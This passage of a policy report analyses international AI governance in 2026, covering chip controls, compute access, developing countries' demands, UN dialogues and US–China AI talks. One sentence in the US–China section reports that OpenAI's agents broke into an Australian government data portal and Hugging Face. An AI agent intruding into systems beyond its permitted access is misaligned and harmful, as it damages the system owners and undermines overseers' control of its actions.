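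Separate controls on chip sales to China remained, though the Commerce Department loosened them in January 2026. It began to review sales case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not the newest. Other restrictions still had a strong effect in September 2026. Research collected in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch also found trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

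Export controls already divide compute between countries, and the United States can change them without anyone's consent. Under an agreement on access, it would give up some of that freedom. Other governments might also doubt a promise of access because of the diffusion framework. The United States announced these limits on most of the world and abandoned them within four months, which is less time than it takes to plan a data centre.

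Governments can buy compute themselves, but private companies have overtaken them. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year between 2019 and March 2025, compared with 1.9 for government and academic systems. The largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that countries pool their computing resources, infrastructure and expertise, and cites plans in the European Union, Brazil and Africa. Governments can also buy "sovereign AI" packages. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI among the sellers, so a government that wants to depend less on foreign suppliers may still sign a contract with one.

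### Forecasts for poorer countries

The International Monetary Fund estimated in July 2026 that Sub-Saharan Africa would gain about 4% from AI over a decade, or roughly 0.4% a year. That would be welcome but modest. Forecasts for larger economies are no more certain. The panel cites one estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, and others that it will raise output by 5–7%. In an extreme scenario where machines take over nearly all work, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply.

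Better forecasts of AI's capabilities would not remove most of this disagreement. The panel describes a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and people with strong forecasting records. The economists' median forecast was that US productivity would grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, or by 1.9–2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. But most of the disagreement was within each scenario, where the experts assumed the same progress in AI and differed about how labour markets would absorb it.

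Another weakness of forecasts for poor countries is that most of the underlying studies come from the United States and Europe and cover formal, English-language, digital work. Earlier IMF research, which the panel cites, found that jobs in developing economies are less exposed to AI and that these economies are less ready to use it. Lower exposure means fewer workers at risk of replacement, but also fewer tasks that AI can speed up.

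Countries could still dispute how the gains from AI are shared even if an accurate forecast showed that everybody would gain. Suppose a rich country has an income of $50,000 a person, a poor one has $2,000, and AI raises both by 4%. People in the rich country gain $2,000 each and people in the poor one $80. If the rich country gains 8% instead, while the poor one still gains 4%, its income goes from 25 times the poor country's to about 26 times. The poor country is better off in both cases and, on these figures, has no reason to wish AI had never arrived, but it may still refuse to sign a treaty that treats the outcome as fair.

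### Whether open-weight models narrow the gap

Developers of an open-weight model publish its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Users can adapt the model to a local language and keep sensitive data on their own hardware, and the developer can't withdraw their copy.

Open-weight models can clearly narrow the gap in access to a decent model, but they do less to narrow the gap in the ability to build the next one. The panel notes that users can adapt an open-weight model but can't reproduce it without the training data and other components. Cheaper training might help followers more. The World Bank credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with showing that developers can cut training costs substantially. But a leader with more chips can use the same methods and may keep its advantage.

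A panel could settle much of this by tracking how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones, what they cost to run, and whether firms in poor countries use them. It could not decide how much risk to accept in return for access to these models. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see or stop the misuse. Countries that agree on the probability of an attack may still disagree about whether the exchange is fair, because one gains cheap medical software and another expects cyberattacks. The choice of supplier is also political. Chatham House describes other countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones.

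### Whether a country needs its own data centres

Experts appear to disagree about whether countries need domestic compute. The World Bank treats compute as something countries can import and warns that a domestic data centre needs cheap, reliable energy and many local customers. Three rich countries, Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore, have temporarily stopped building new data centres to protect their power grids. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that fast adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier. The panel, however, writes that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy, leverage and national security.

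Who holds the compute and who gains from AI are mostly different questions. A firm can use AI productively from a data centre abroad, as long as its internet connection is good and it doesn't need instant responses. Local start-ups and scientists may have a harder time, and the NZ Herald reports that countries with little AI compute are running into limits in research and struggling to keep talented people. But the strongest argument for domestic compute is that it protects a country if a foreign government or company cuts off the service.

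Suppose a domestic data centre costs a country $10 million a year more than renting the same capacity from abroad, and losing that service would cost it $200 million. If the centre would prevent the whole loss, it is worth building when the chance of a cut-off exceeds 5% a year. If it would prevent only half, because it needs foreign chips and repairs, the chance must exceed 10% a year.

Engineers and economists can estimate the costs, and a panel could publish them. The probability of a cut-off is harder to estimate because it depends on what the US government, the Chinese government or a few companies will decide in circumstances that haven't arisen. Two governments could accept every technical finding and still disagree about that probability, for the same reason that they don't trust each other to keep a treaty. A binding guarantee of supply would make the domestic centre less necessary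 if the buyer believed it.

### Access without skills or electricity

The panel describes a chain from the technology to access, adoption inside organisations, wider diffusion and finally economic results. A subsidy for chips or software affects access, but the later steps depend on trained staff, usable data, reliable power and managers willing to change how people work.

The evidence on this question is better than on the others because researchers can run trials. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than those without AI, and those who used a tutoring version with guided hints did 127% better. When the researchers later tested the students without help, the ordinary-chatbot group did worse than students who had never had it. The tutoring version largely avoided that harm. The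 difference between the two AI groups came from the design of the tool, not the amount of compute.

Health projects have had more encouraging results. Community health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI assistant that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found improved outcomes with a similar tool in English. Both projects worked through existing health services, so they don't show what would happen in a district with no clinic. A successful pilot also may not continue after its outside funding and technical staff are gone.

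A panel could probably make the most progress on this question. It could collect trials from poor countries, compare sites with and without steady power or trained staff, and estimate how much each adds. If access alone turned out to achieve little, an offer of free chips would be worth less as a side payment than its market price suggests, and a supplier who knew this could no longer present the offer as generous. The parties would then have to bargain over power lines, salaries and training, which cost money for decades.

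## Statements and surveys on what developing countries want

What a country will accept as payment depends on what it wants, and in 2026 developing countries spoke publicly about this at length. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, chaired the UN General Assembly's debate that September. According to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), he counted 128 delegations that spoke about AI, up from five in the debate four years earlier. Speeches are weak evidence of what a government would settle for, because it risks little by asking and negotiators start by asking for more than they expect to get, but they are better evidence of what it thinks it lacks.

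### Six demands

Cheap access to existing models is probably the easiest demand to meet, because a company that charges less in a poorer country loses little if customers there would never have paid the full price. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh asked for affordable access to modern technologies so that the digital divide would not "become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also wants open-source AI, which it argues suits local languages and keeps countries from being locked in to one supplier (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

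Domestic compute costs much more. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the Assembly that each nation has a right to "the development of its own models". That right is hard to exercise without chips that are safe from being switched off from abroad. Gabon's digital economy minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, wanted something less ambitious, smaller systems that people adapt to their own region. He said in Geneva that poorer economies "can't even aspire to doing AI in the way the big economies are", according to a machine transcript from the UN.

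Many of the requests for finance concern the Global Fund that Guterres has proposed. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, backed it, saying that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". WAM's *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice* (2026) reports that Guterres stressed the importance of the fund having support from the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. The South Centre also wants the fund, but does not say how much money it should have or who should pay into it. The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), from a coalition of civil-society organisations, asks for a way to track whether the money arrives.

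The South Centre uses its strongest language on technology transfer, saying that the sharing of knowledge and technology "should be mandated" by governments, not just encouraged. That goes well beyond the resolution on AI capacity-building that China sponsored in the General Assembly in 2024. The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote and with United States support, but it is not binding. Private companies own most of the technology, so to carry out a mandate, a government would have to buy it from them or force them to hand it over. A supplier could also refuse to share the most capable models on grounds of safety, and the recipient might suspect a commercial motive. A trusted assessment of what a particular model can do would help by showing whether the stated danger was real.

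Some demands are for payment. The South Centre wants governments to classify AI training data as "a sovereign resource", so that developing countries control how others use their national data and share in the proceeds. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) extends the complaint to the poorly treated workers who help train the models, and to the minerals, land, energy and water that the industry uses. Suminwa connected AI infrastructure with her country's cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked AI to Africa's minerals and called for more processing on the continent. Minerals probably give a country more leverage than data does, because developers can often train on text from elsewhere, while factories that need a scarce metal have fewer suppliers.

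The last demand is for a vote on the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", as The Straits Times reported. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) explains that a vote matters even to countries that regulate AI themselves, because European Union standards tend to spread abroad (the Brussels effect) and may not fit other countries' laws, economies or capacity to enforce them. A vote costs no money, but the present rule-makers would have to give up some control, which they may value more than the money a few data centres would cost.

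Most of these demands would remain even if governments agreed on the risks of AI. A government that wants royalties on its data or a say in standards would want them whether the chance of a catastrophe were 1% or 20%.

### Speeches about slowing down

Only some governments addressed restraint directly, and their objections differed. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". His speech was the clearest example of a distributional objection from that week, because he did not dispute the danger but wanted to know who would control access to the technology once development slowed. A pause might answer his objection if it guaranteed access to existing models and Pakistan believed the guarantee.

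Nigeria's position is harder to interpret. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Calling a fear paranoid suggests that the evidence doesn't support it. But Shettima also said that AI could be used to wage war, before turning to what it could do for health, schools and farming. A government that accepted the usual estimates of danger and expected large gains could have given the same speech. Nigeria has also shown concern for safety at home. Okolo and Raji describe a bill before its House of Representatives that provides for risk assessment, mitigation and penalties. It was one of four bills that passed their second reading together in December 2024.

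Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to government control in principle. He said it would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and he promised not to regulate in advance. It is not obvious that a better risk estimate or a side payment would change his mind. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, by contrast, wanted a UN convention on AI soon.

The United States, the richest country, gave the bluntest denial of the danger. President Donald Trump has called AI risks a "hoax" and told the Assembly that people were exaggerating them, as they had exaggerated climate change. If he meant it, the widest factual dispute at the Assembly was between the United States and governments such as Pakistan's, and a scientific panel would be useful mainly if it could persuade the United States. His speech is also consistent with wanting to protect the American lead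 in AI.

### Countries with different needs

Countries in the "Global South" would ask for quite different things in a negotiation. India wants to build its own models and eventually supply them to other countries. Jaishankar said that AI would be "very much part of our partnership agenda with the global South", which makes India a prospective seller to countries that other speakers describe as buyers. A treaty that capped new developers at their present level would hurt India more than it would hurt a country with no plans to train a large model.

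The richer Gulf states hardly need a global fund. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and several American companies announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates had the money and energy for it but needed American permission to import the chips. A dependable export licence would be a valuable concession to them.

Brazil already hosts AI compute, but American companies own some of the data centres, so it has reason to care about control as well as access. In 2024 its government announced a plan to spend about 23 billion reais over four years, partly on a national supercomputer and on models trained in Portuguese. In Kenya, a proposed law would license AI and robotics work. Okolo and Raji report that critics fear it would hinder innovation and that the authorities would struggle to enforce it.

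The least developed countries start with less AI capacity. In May 2026, Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, asked for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, according to iAfrica's *Zambia and China Push for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Forum*. Zambia co-chairs the UN's Group of Friends for AI Capacity-Building with China. Countries like Zambia are also included in fewer international discussions about AI. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that France brought India, Brazil, Kenya, Egypt and South Korea into the discussions at the G7 summit in June. None of the five is among the least developed countries.

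Developing countries are also choosing between suppliers. In June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, a group led by the United States that aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. El Salvador's ambassador to the UN co-chaired the Geneva dialogue less than two weeks after her country joined Pax Silica. A government that expects chips or investment from such a group may have less reason to hold out for a common fund.

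These differences make a uniform offer wasteful. Free use of a foreign model is worth little to a government that is building its own, and a grant for data centres is worth little to Abu Dhabi. In principle, a supplier could save money by offering each country what it values most. But countries that negotiate separately lose the bargaining power they would have as a group, and those with the least to offer in return would probably lose most.

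### Adoption or independence

Most of the governments quoted so far want more AI, sooner and on better terms, but many civil-society groups from the same countries doubt that more AI would be better. In a joint statement, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance call AI's current course neocolonial. They blame a handful of American and Chinese companies, which they say control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. They want governments to "end AI extractivism", hold those companies to account and build public compute.

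They also want governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, familiar from climate treaties, every country has a duty to act, but more is expected of those that did more to cause the problem and have more means to solve it. The Global Digital Justice Forum's own submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), calls for the principle to be recognised as a "ground norm". Applied to restraint, it would presumably place most of the burden on the United States and China. It would also cause disagreement over how much to expect of India, which is poor per person but has serious ambitions in AI.

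In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta, researchers at Digital Futures Lab in India, question an assumption behind the governments' requests. Like McNeil, they doubt that lack of access is the main problem. They ask whose capital benefits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and whether AI works in development projects at all. The trials in Türkiye, Rwanda and Kenya gave mixed answers to the second question.

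The disagreement between governments and these groups affects what a negotiator can count as compensation. A minister who wants hospitals to use AI next year would see a subsidised contract with an American cloud company as a gain, while someone who thinks dependence is the problem would see it as part of the harm. If a leader used such a contract to get a government's signature, the next government or the courts might want to undo the deal.

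The critics do not oppose AI outright, and they support capacity-building. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, a civil-society account of the Geneva meeting, asks governments to commit to capacity development, including institutional and human-rights capacity. It also calls for prohibitions, which CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises as covering biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats. These bans restrict particular uses, so a government could accept all of them without slowing the training of any frontier model.

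### The consultation before Geneva

The UN's consultation before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance seems to put numbers on this division. The UN asked governments, organisations and individuals what the dialogue should achieve, and had received 1,532 unique submissions by the end of April 2026, according to its *FAQ* on the dialogue. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups ranked safety first. Over five hundred submissions included a request for the process to continue.

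The survey form completed by the OECD (2026) lists seven themes, including "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and "AI capacity-building". Respondents could select up to four, so they could pick both, and they were not asked to put their choices in order. Tanner and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as a split and ask how global bodies should choose between the two aims. The press release gives no counts and doesn't explain the ranking, but officials probably counted how often each group picked each theme.

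Such a ranking can make groups that nearly agree look opposed. Suppose 100 governments reply, and 90 pick capacity-building while 85 pick safety. Capacity-building ranks first, but at least 75 governments must have picked both. If 85 of 100 civil-society groups pick capacity-building and 90 pick safety, safety ranks first among them, but again at least 75 must have picked both. The count for each theme would differ by only five between the governments and the civil-society groups.

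The wording also matters because the form asked which themes reflected each respondent's priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The OECD said its selection reflected its "potential contribution". A government with no frontier developers might worry more about unsafe AI but still pick capacity-building, because it can train its own civil servants, while making frontier models safe falls to others. Other respondents may have expressed concern about safety through a separate theme, "transparency, accountability, and human oversight", which also ranked high.

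The ranking also does not compare rich countries with poor ones, because the press release puts all governments in one group. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share of any group. Many of the respondents who put safety first may therefore have come from developing countries. Since respondents chose whether to take part, the totals describe only the people who wrote in. They also do not show how much safety any respondent would give up for a data centre, which a negotiator would need to know.

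### Opinion surveys and the reasons for optimism

Several surveys of the public have found more enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries. Ipsos (2024) questioned nearly 24,000 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024 for *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2024*. In Indonesia, 80% said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

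In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed over 28,000 adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited.

Part of the gap between countries may come from who answered the surveys. Ipsos polls people online and warns that its samples in several poorer countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. These respondents may have more in common with urban professionals in rich countries than with farmers in their own. All three surveys were conducted before the breaches of summer 2026.

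If the gap is real, Indonesians may think harm is less likely than Americans do. Or both may expect the same harm, but Indonesians have more to gain from a cheap tutor or a diagnosis where there is no doctor. A scientific panel might change beliefs about harm but not how much people stand to gain. Asking whether benefits exceed drawbacks doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a person could answer yes if they saw a small risk and a modest gain, or a large risk and an enormous gain.

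Pew found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. This suggests that differences in beliefs, or at least in information, may partly explain why people in poorer countries are calmer about AI. More news could make them either keener or more afraid.

None of these three surveys separates beliefs about risk from stakes, though a survey could. Interviewers would first ask people how likely a particular harm is within, say, ten years, and whether they welcome the technology. They would then tell everyone to assume the same likelihood and ask again whether they welcome it. If 80% in a poor country and 40% in a rich one welcomed it at first, and the figures then became 62% and 58%, differing beliefs would explain 36 of the original 40 points between them. With second figures of 78% and 42%,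 beliefs would explain only 4 points, and the rest would reflect what people expect to gain or how much they mind the harm. Some respondents would ignore the instruction and answer from their own estimate, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of beliefs.

### Who would bear the harm

Poorer countries could be more optimistic about AI and still have more to fear from it. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize warned in New York that poorly governed AI could "expose critical systems", put people out of work and leave developing countries dependent on others. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input* is based on the view that AI brings Africans different opportunities and challenges than it brings people elsewhere.

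The African Union's strategy of July 2024 has the most detailed official list of such harms, which Okolo and Raji describe as falling into four categories. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. These risks are a current concern in Africa, where foreign companies have left behind polluted mines and oil spills. System-level risks include bias and failures of data protection. Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. Risks to African values include disinformation, damage to democracy and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

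That summary does not include loss of control over very capable systems, the main danger cited in calls for a pause. African officials and frontier researchers may therefore mean different things by "safety". If a panel gave both groups the same estimate of the probability of losing control, the African officials would still learn little about the harms on their own list. They might reasonably ask why a treaty should deal with one danger and leave out the others.

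Aneja and Gupta want governments to act on harms that researchers have already documented, through mandatory disclosures by frontier companies and enforceable red lines. They criticise the Geneva meeting for placing opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. In their view, then, safety is in the South's interest, and the emphasis on access partly hides this.

In the earlier example of two states, greater vulnerability would make a pause more valuable. A country with few security specialists and no spare hospital capacity might lose 150 from an accident in which a rich state would lose 100. A pause that lowers the risk by 8 percentage points would then be worth 12 to that country. If it has no AI industry and keeps its access to existing models, it might lose 1 by pausing, for a net gain of 11. But if the pause delayed medicines and teaching tools worth more than 12, the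 country would be better off without one. A government that expects such losses can accept everything these scholars say about vulnerability and still oppose a pause.

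## The diplomatic record of what has stood in the way of AI agreements

Since early 2025, governments have accepted some texts and institutions on AI and refused others. For each refusal, the questions are who refused, why, and whether that government would have agreed if it had shared the others' estimate of the danger. This evidence is indirect, because no government has yet had to accept or reject a treaty that would stop a training run. So far, governments have argued over declarations, a committee, rival organisations and a hotline.

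### From Paris to Delhi

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The closing statement had about sixty signatories, including China, and set out general aims such as narrowing digital divides, keeping AI safe and avoiding concentrated markets. The United States and Britain did not sign. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The United States gave no formal reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI and that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

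Britain wanted the statement to say more about danger, while Vance wanted governments to talk about it less. If both governments had thought the risk was higher, Britain would have had a stronger reason to reject such a mild text, though the American position might have changed. Both already had common evidence in the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's team had published two weeks earlier with advisers whom the American, British and Chinese governments had helped to nominate. This is only weak evidence that disagreement about the facts was not the obstacle, because governments can read the same report and draw different conclusions.

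A year later the General Assembly, which had created its scientific panel without a vote, voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's forty members. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She added that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

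That vote casts doubt on the expectation that agreement on the facts will come first. The United States opposed the panel that was meant to supply the facts, and its objection was about authority, which no finding about AI can settle. It failed to stop the panel, and two Americans serve on it. But a government that rejects the panel can ignore its findings without disputing any of them.

Later that month India hosted the next summit in New Delhi. Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, and this time the United States and Britain were among them, along with China. The declaration relied on voluntary cooperation and respect for national sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

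The American government had not visibly changed its view of the danger between the Paris and Delhi summits. The comparison is rough, because the host, the wording and the politics all differed. Still, it suggests that the United States will sign a text about AI as long as nobody gains authority over it. Getting its signature meant accepting a declaration that obliges nobody to do anything.

### The Geneva dialogue

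All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. There was no treaty for them to sign or refuse. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summarised the discussion.

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of a summary by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI can do a great deal for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment is essential. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is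 that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

On the second area, the co-chairs heard broad agreement that the gaps exist and that closing them takes money, but they did not say who should provide it. None of the four areas mentions slowing frontier development.

The delegations also had different purposes, as Tanner and colleagues describe. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The European Union's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

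The Geneva meeting, where the panel's members presented their preliminary report, is the closest thing so far to a test of the panel's usefulness. Experts and officials who discussed the summer's meetings at a private session two weeks later thought that views of the risks were converging, partly because of that report and the International AI Safety Report. They also found the Geneva discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. The Assembly has provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Views of the risks may therefore have converged while negotiating positions stayed the same, although a few weeks is very little time for positions to change.

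### China's organisation and Pax Silica

That summer, each of the two leading powers was also recruiting members for its own group. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Its headquarters is tentatively in Shanghai. The Chinese government presents it as a way for countries to build their own capability instead of asking to join an exclusive club. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, brought that group to 24 in June 2026.

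Neither group offers its members much yet. Speakers at the July session described the Chinese organisation as more about optics than clear commitments, with no Western and few African participants. One suggestion was that China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy. In its first call for proposals under Pax Silica, Washington expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, or $150 million in total at most. Many of its partners instead wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

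Each power has in effect declined to put its chips, models and money into a common pool run jointly with others. Both say that their groups are about supply, growth and capability, and a shared estimate of catastrophic risk would probably not have changed which group a country joined. This is some of the clearest evidence that governments are divided over distribution. It is less clear that this division prevents restraint, because the leaders of the two rival groups could still agree on a limit between themselves.

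### September at the United Nations

On 22 September, Guterres asked the General Assembly to prepare for "the responsible pacing of AI". His request was supported by the panel's new brief on the Hugging Face breach. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes the brief as warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Less than an hour later, Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology.

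More than twenty countries had just called for human control over advanced AI, in the declaration led by Finland and Norway. Neither the United States nor China signed it, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Doubt about the danger probably doesn't explain China's absence, because President Xi Jinping said two months later that AI must always remain under human control. China may have disliked the proposal for an institution that could enable verification, or not wanted to sign a text that others had written. It may also not have been asked to sign.

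The Security Council took up AI the next day. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, briefed its members. At that session, Pakistan's foreign minister warned against pacing that turns into gatekeeping. The Council can bind every UN member, but a resolution needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. After Trump's speech, a binding limit had no prospect of passing, whatever the other fourteen members thought of the risk.

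Participants at the July session had expected little of substance from the September meetings unless the United States and China cooperated on particular issues. The two governments did so outside the UN, two days after the Council met.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put the next round in November.

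ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two announcements. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese State Council kept to "AI". The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

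The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so the officials who discuss AI risks also bargain over tariffs. In principle, they could offer a concession on trade in exchange for one on AI. But a quarrel over trade could also end the AI talks.

The incident channel serves an interest both governments share. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal as well as Hugging Face, and a similar accident could hit American or Chinese infrastructure. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how either government would then assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Neither government gains from such confusion, so they have little to bargain over.

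Even so, a useful channel takes a good deal of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained the steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for telling each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Whether it lasted would depend on how well they protected sensitive information. Better shared evidence would help, because officials who agree on what a dangerous failure looks like can agree more easily on when to notify each other, though they would still have to believe what the other side told them.

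Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI, but it mentions no rule for military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

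Kitsch Liao, an Atlantic Council analyst who supports the idea, thinks governments must define which decisions humans have to make. Otherwise, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Research could fill that gap, but it would have to come from outside the UN panel, whose mandate excludes military AI.

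The exchange the two governments had promised for November was a separate meeting. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that they had set it for 27 November, after several rounds of preparation over the agenda and participants. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they did so, each would know more about the other's tests, but neither would have to limit what it built.

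The dispute over chips continued. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI at the summit but no major breakthrough. Both governments could endorse human control over AI and fight over computing power in the same week, so agreeing on one danger did not settle who should have the chips.

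### How much Washington doubts the danger

The best evidence for the factual explanation is Trump's speech to the General Assembly. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns* reported that he had again called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Mint reported instead that he said the people who had promoted the "Russia hoax" were now warning about AI. In both accounts, he dismissed the warnings. No limit on frontier development can work without the United States, so if Trump means what he said, a necessary party does not share the risk assessment.

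But his government acts as if it takes some of the risks seriously. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a classified process for singling out certain frontier models and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it.

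The statements are consistent if the administration believes that hostile use of AI is a real threat, that talk of AI escaping human control is exaggerated, and that no international body should manage either problem. A scientific panel could challenge the second belief, but it could do little to answer the objection to international authority, which the American representative raised in February without disputing any fact about AI.

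Even if the United States accepted the panel's evidence, it might not choose restraint, because its decision would also depend on how it valued the income from AI. Trump has said that AI could come to as much as 25% of American GDP. If he is right and nothing else would replace that income, then by the threshold formula from the economic models, a government that cared only about income should accept up to a 25% risk of losing everything. For a government that valued income as people do in Jones's model with *γ* at 2, the added income would raise utility only from 6 to 6.25, so the highest acceptable risk would be 4%. At an agreed risk of 5–10%, the first government would go ahead and the second would stop.

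### Whether a rival would slow down

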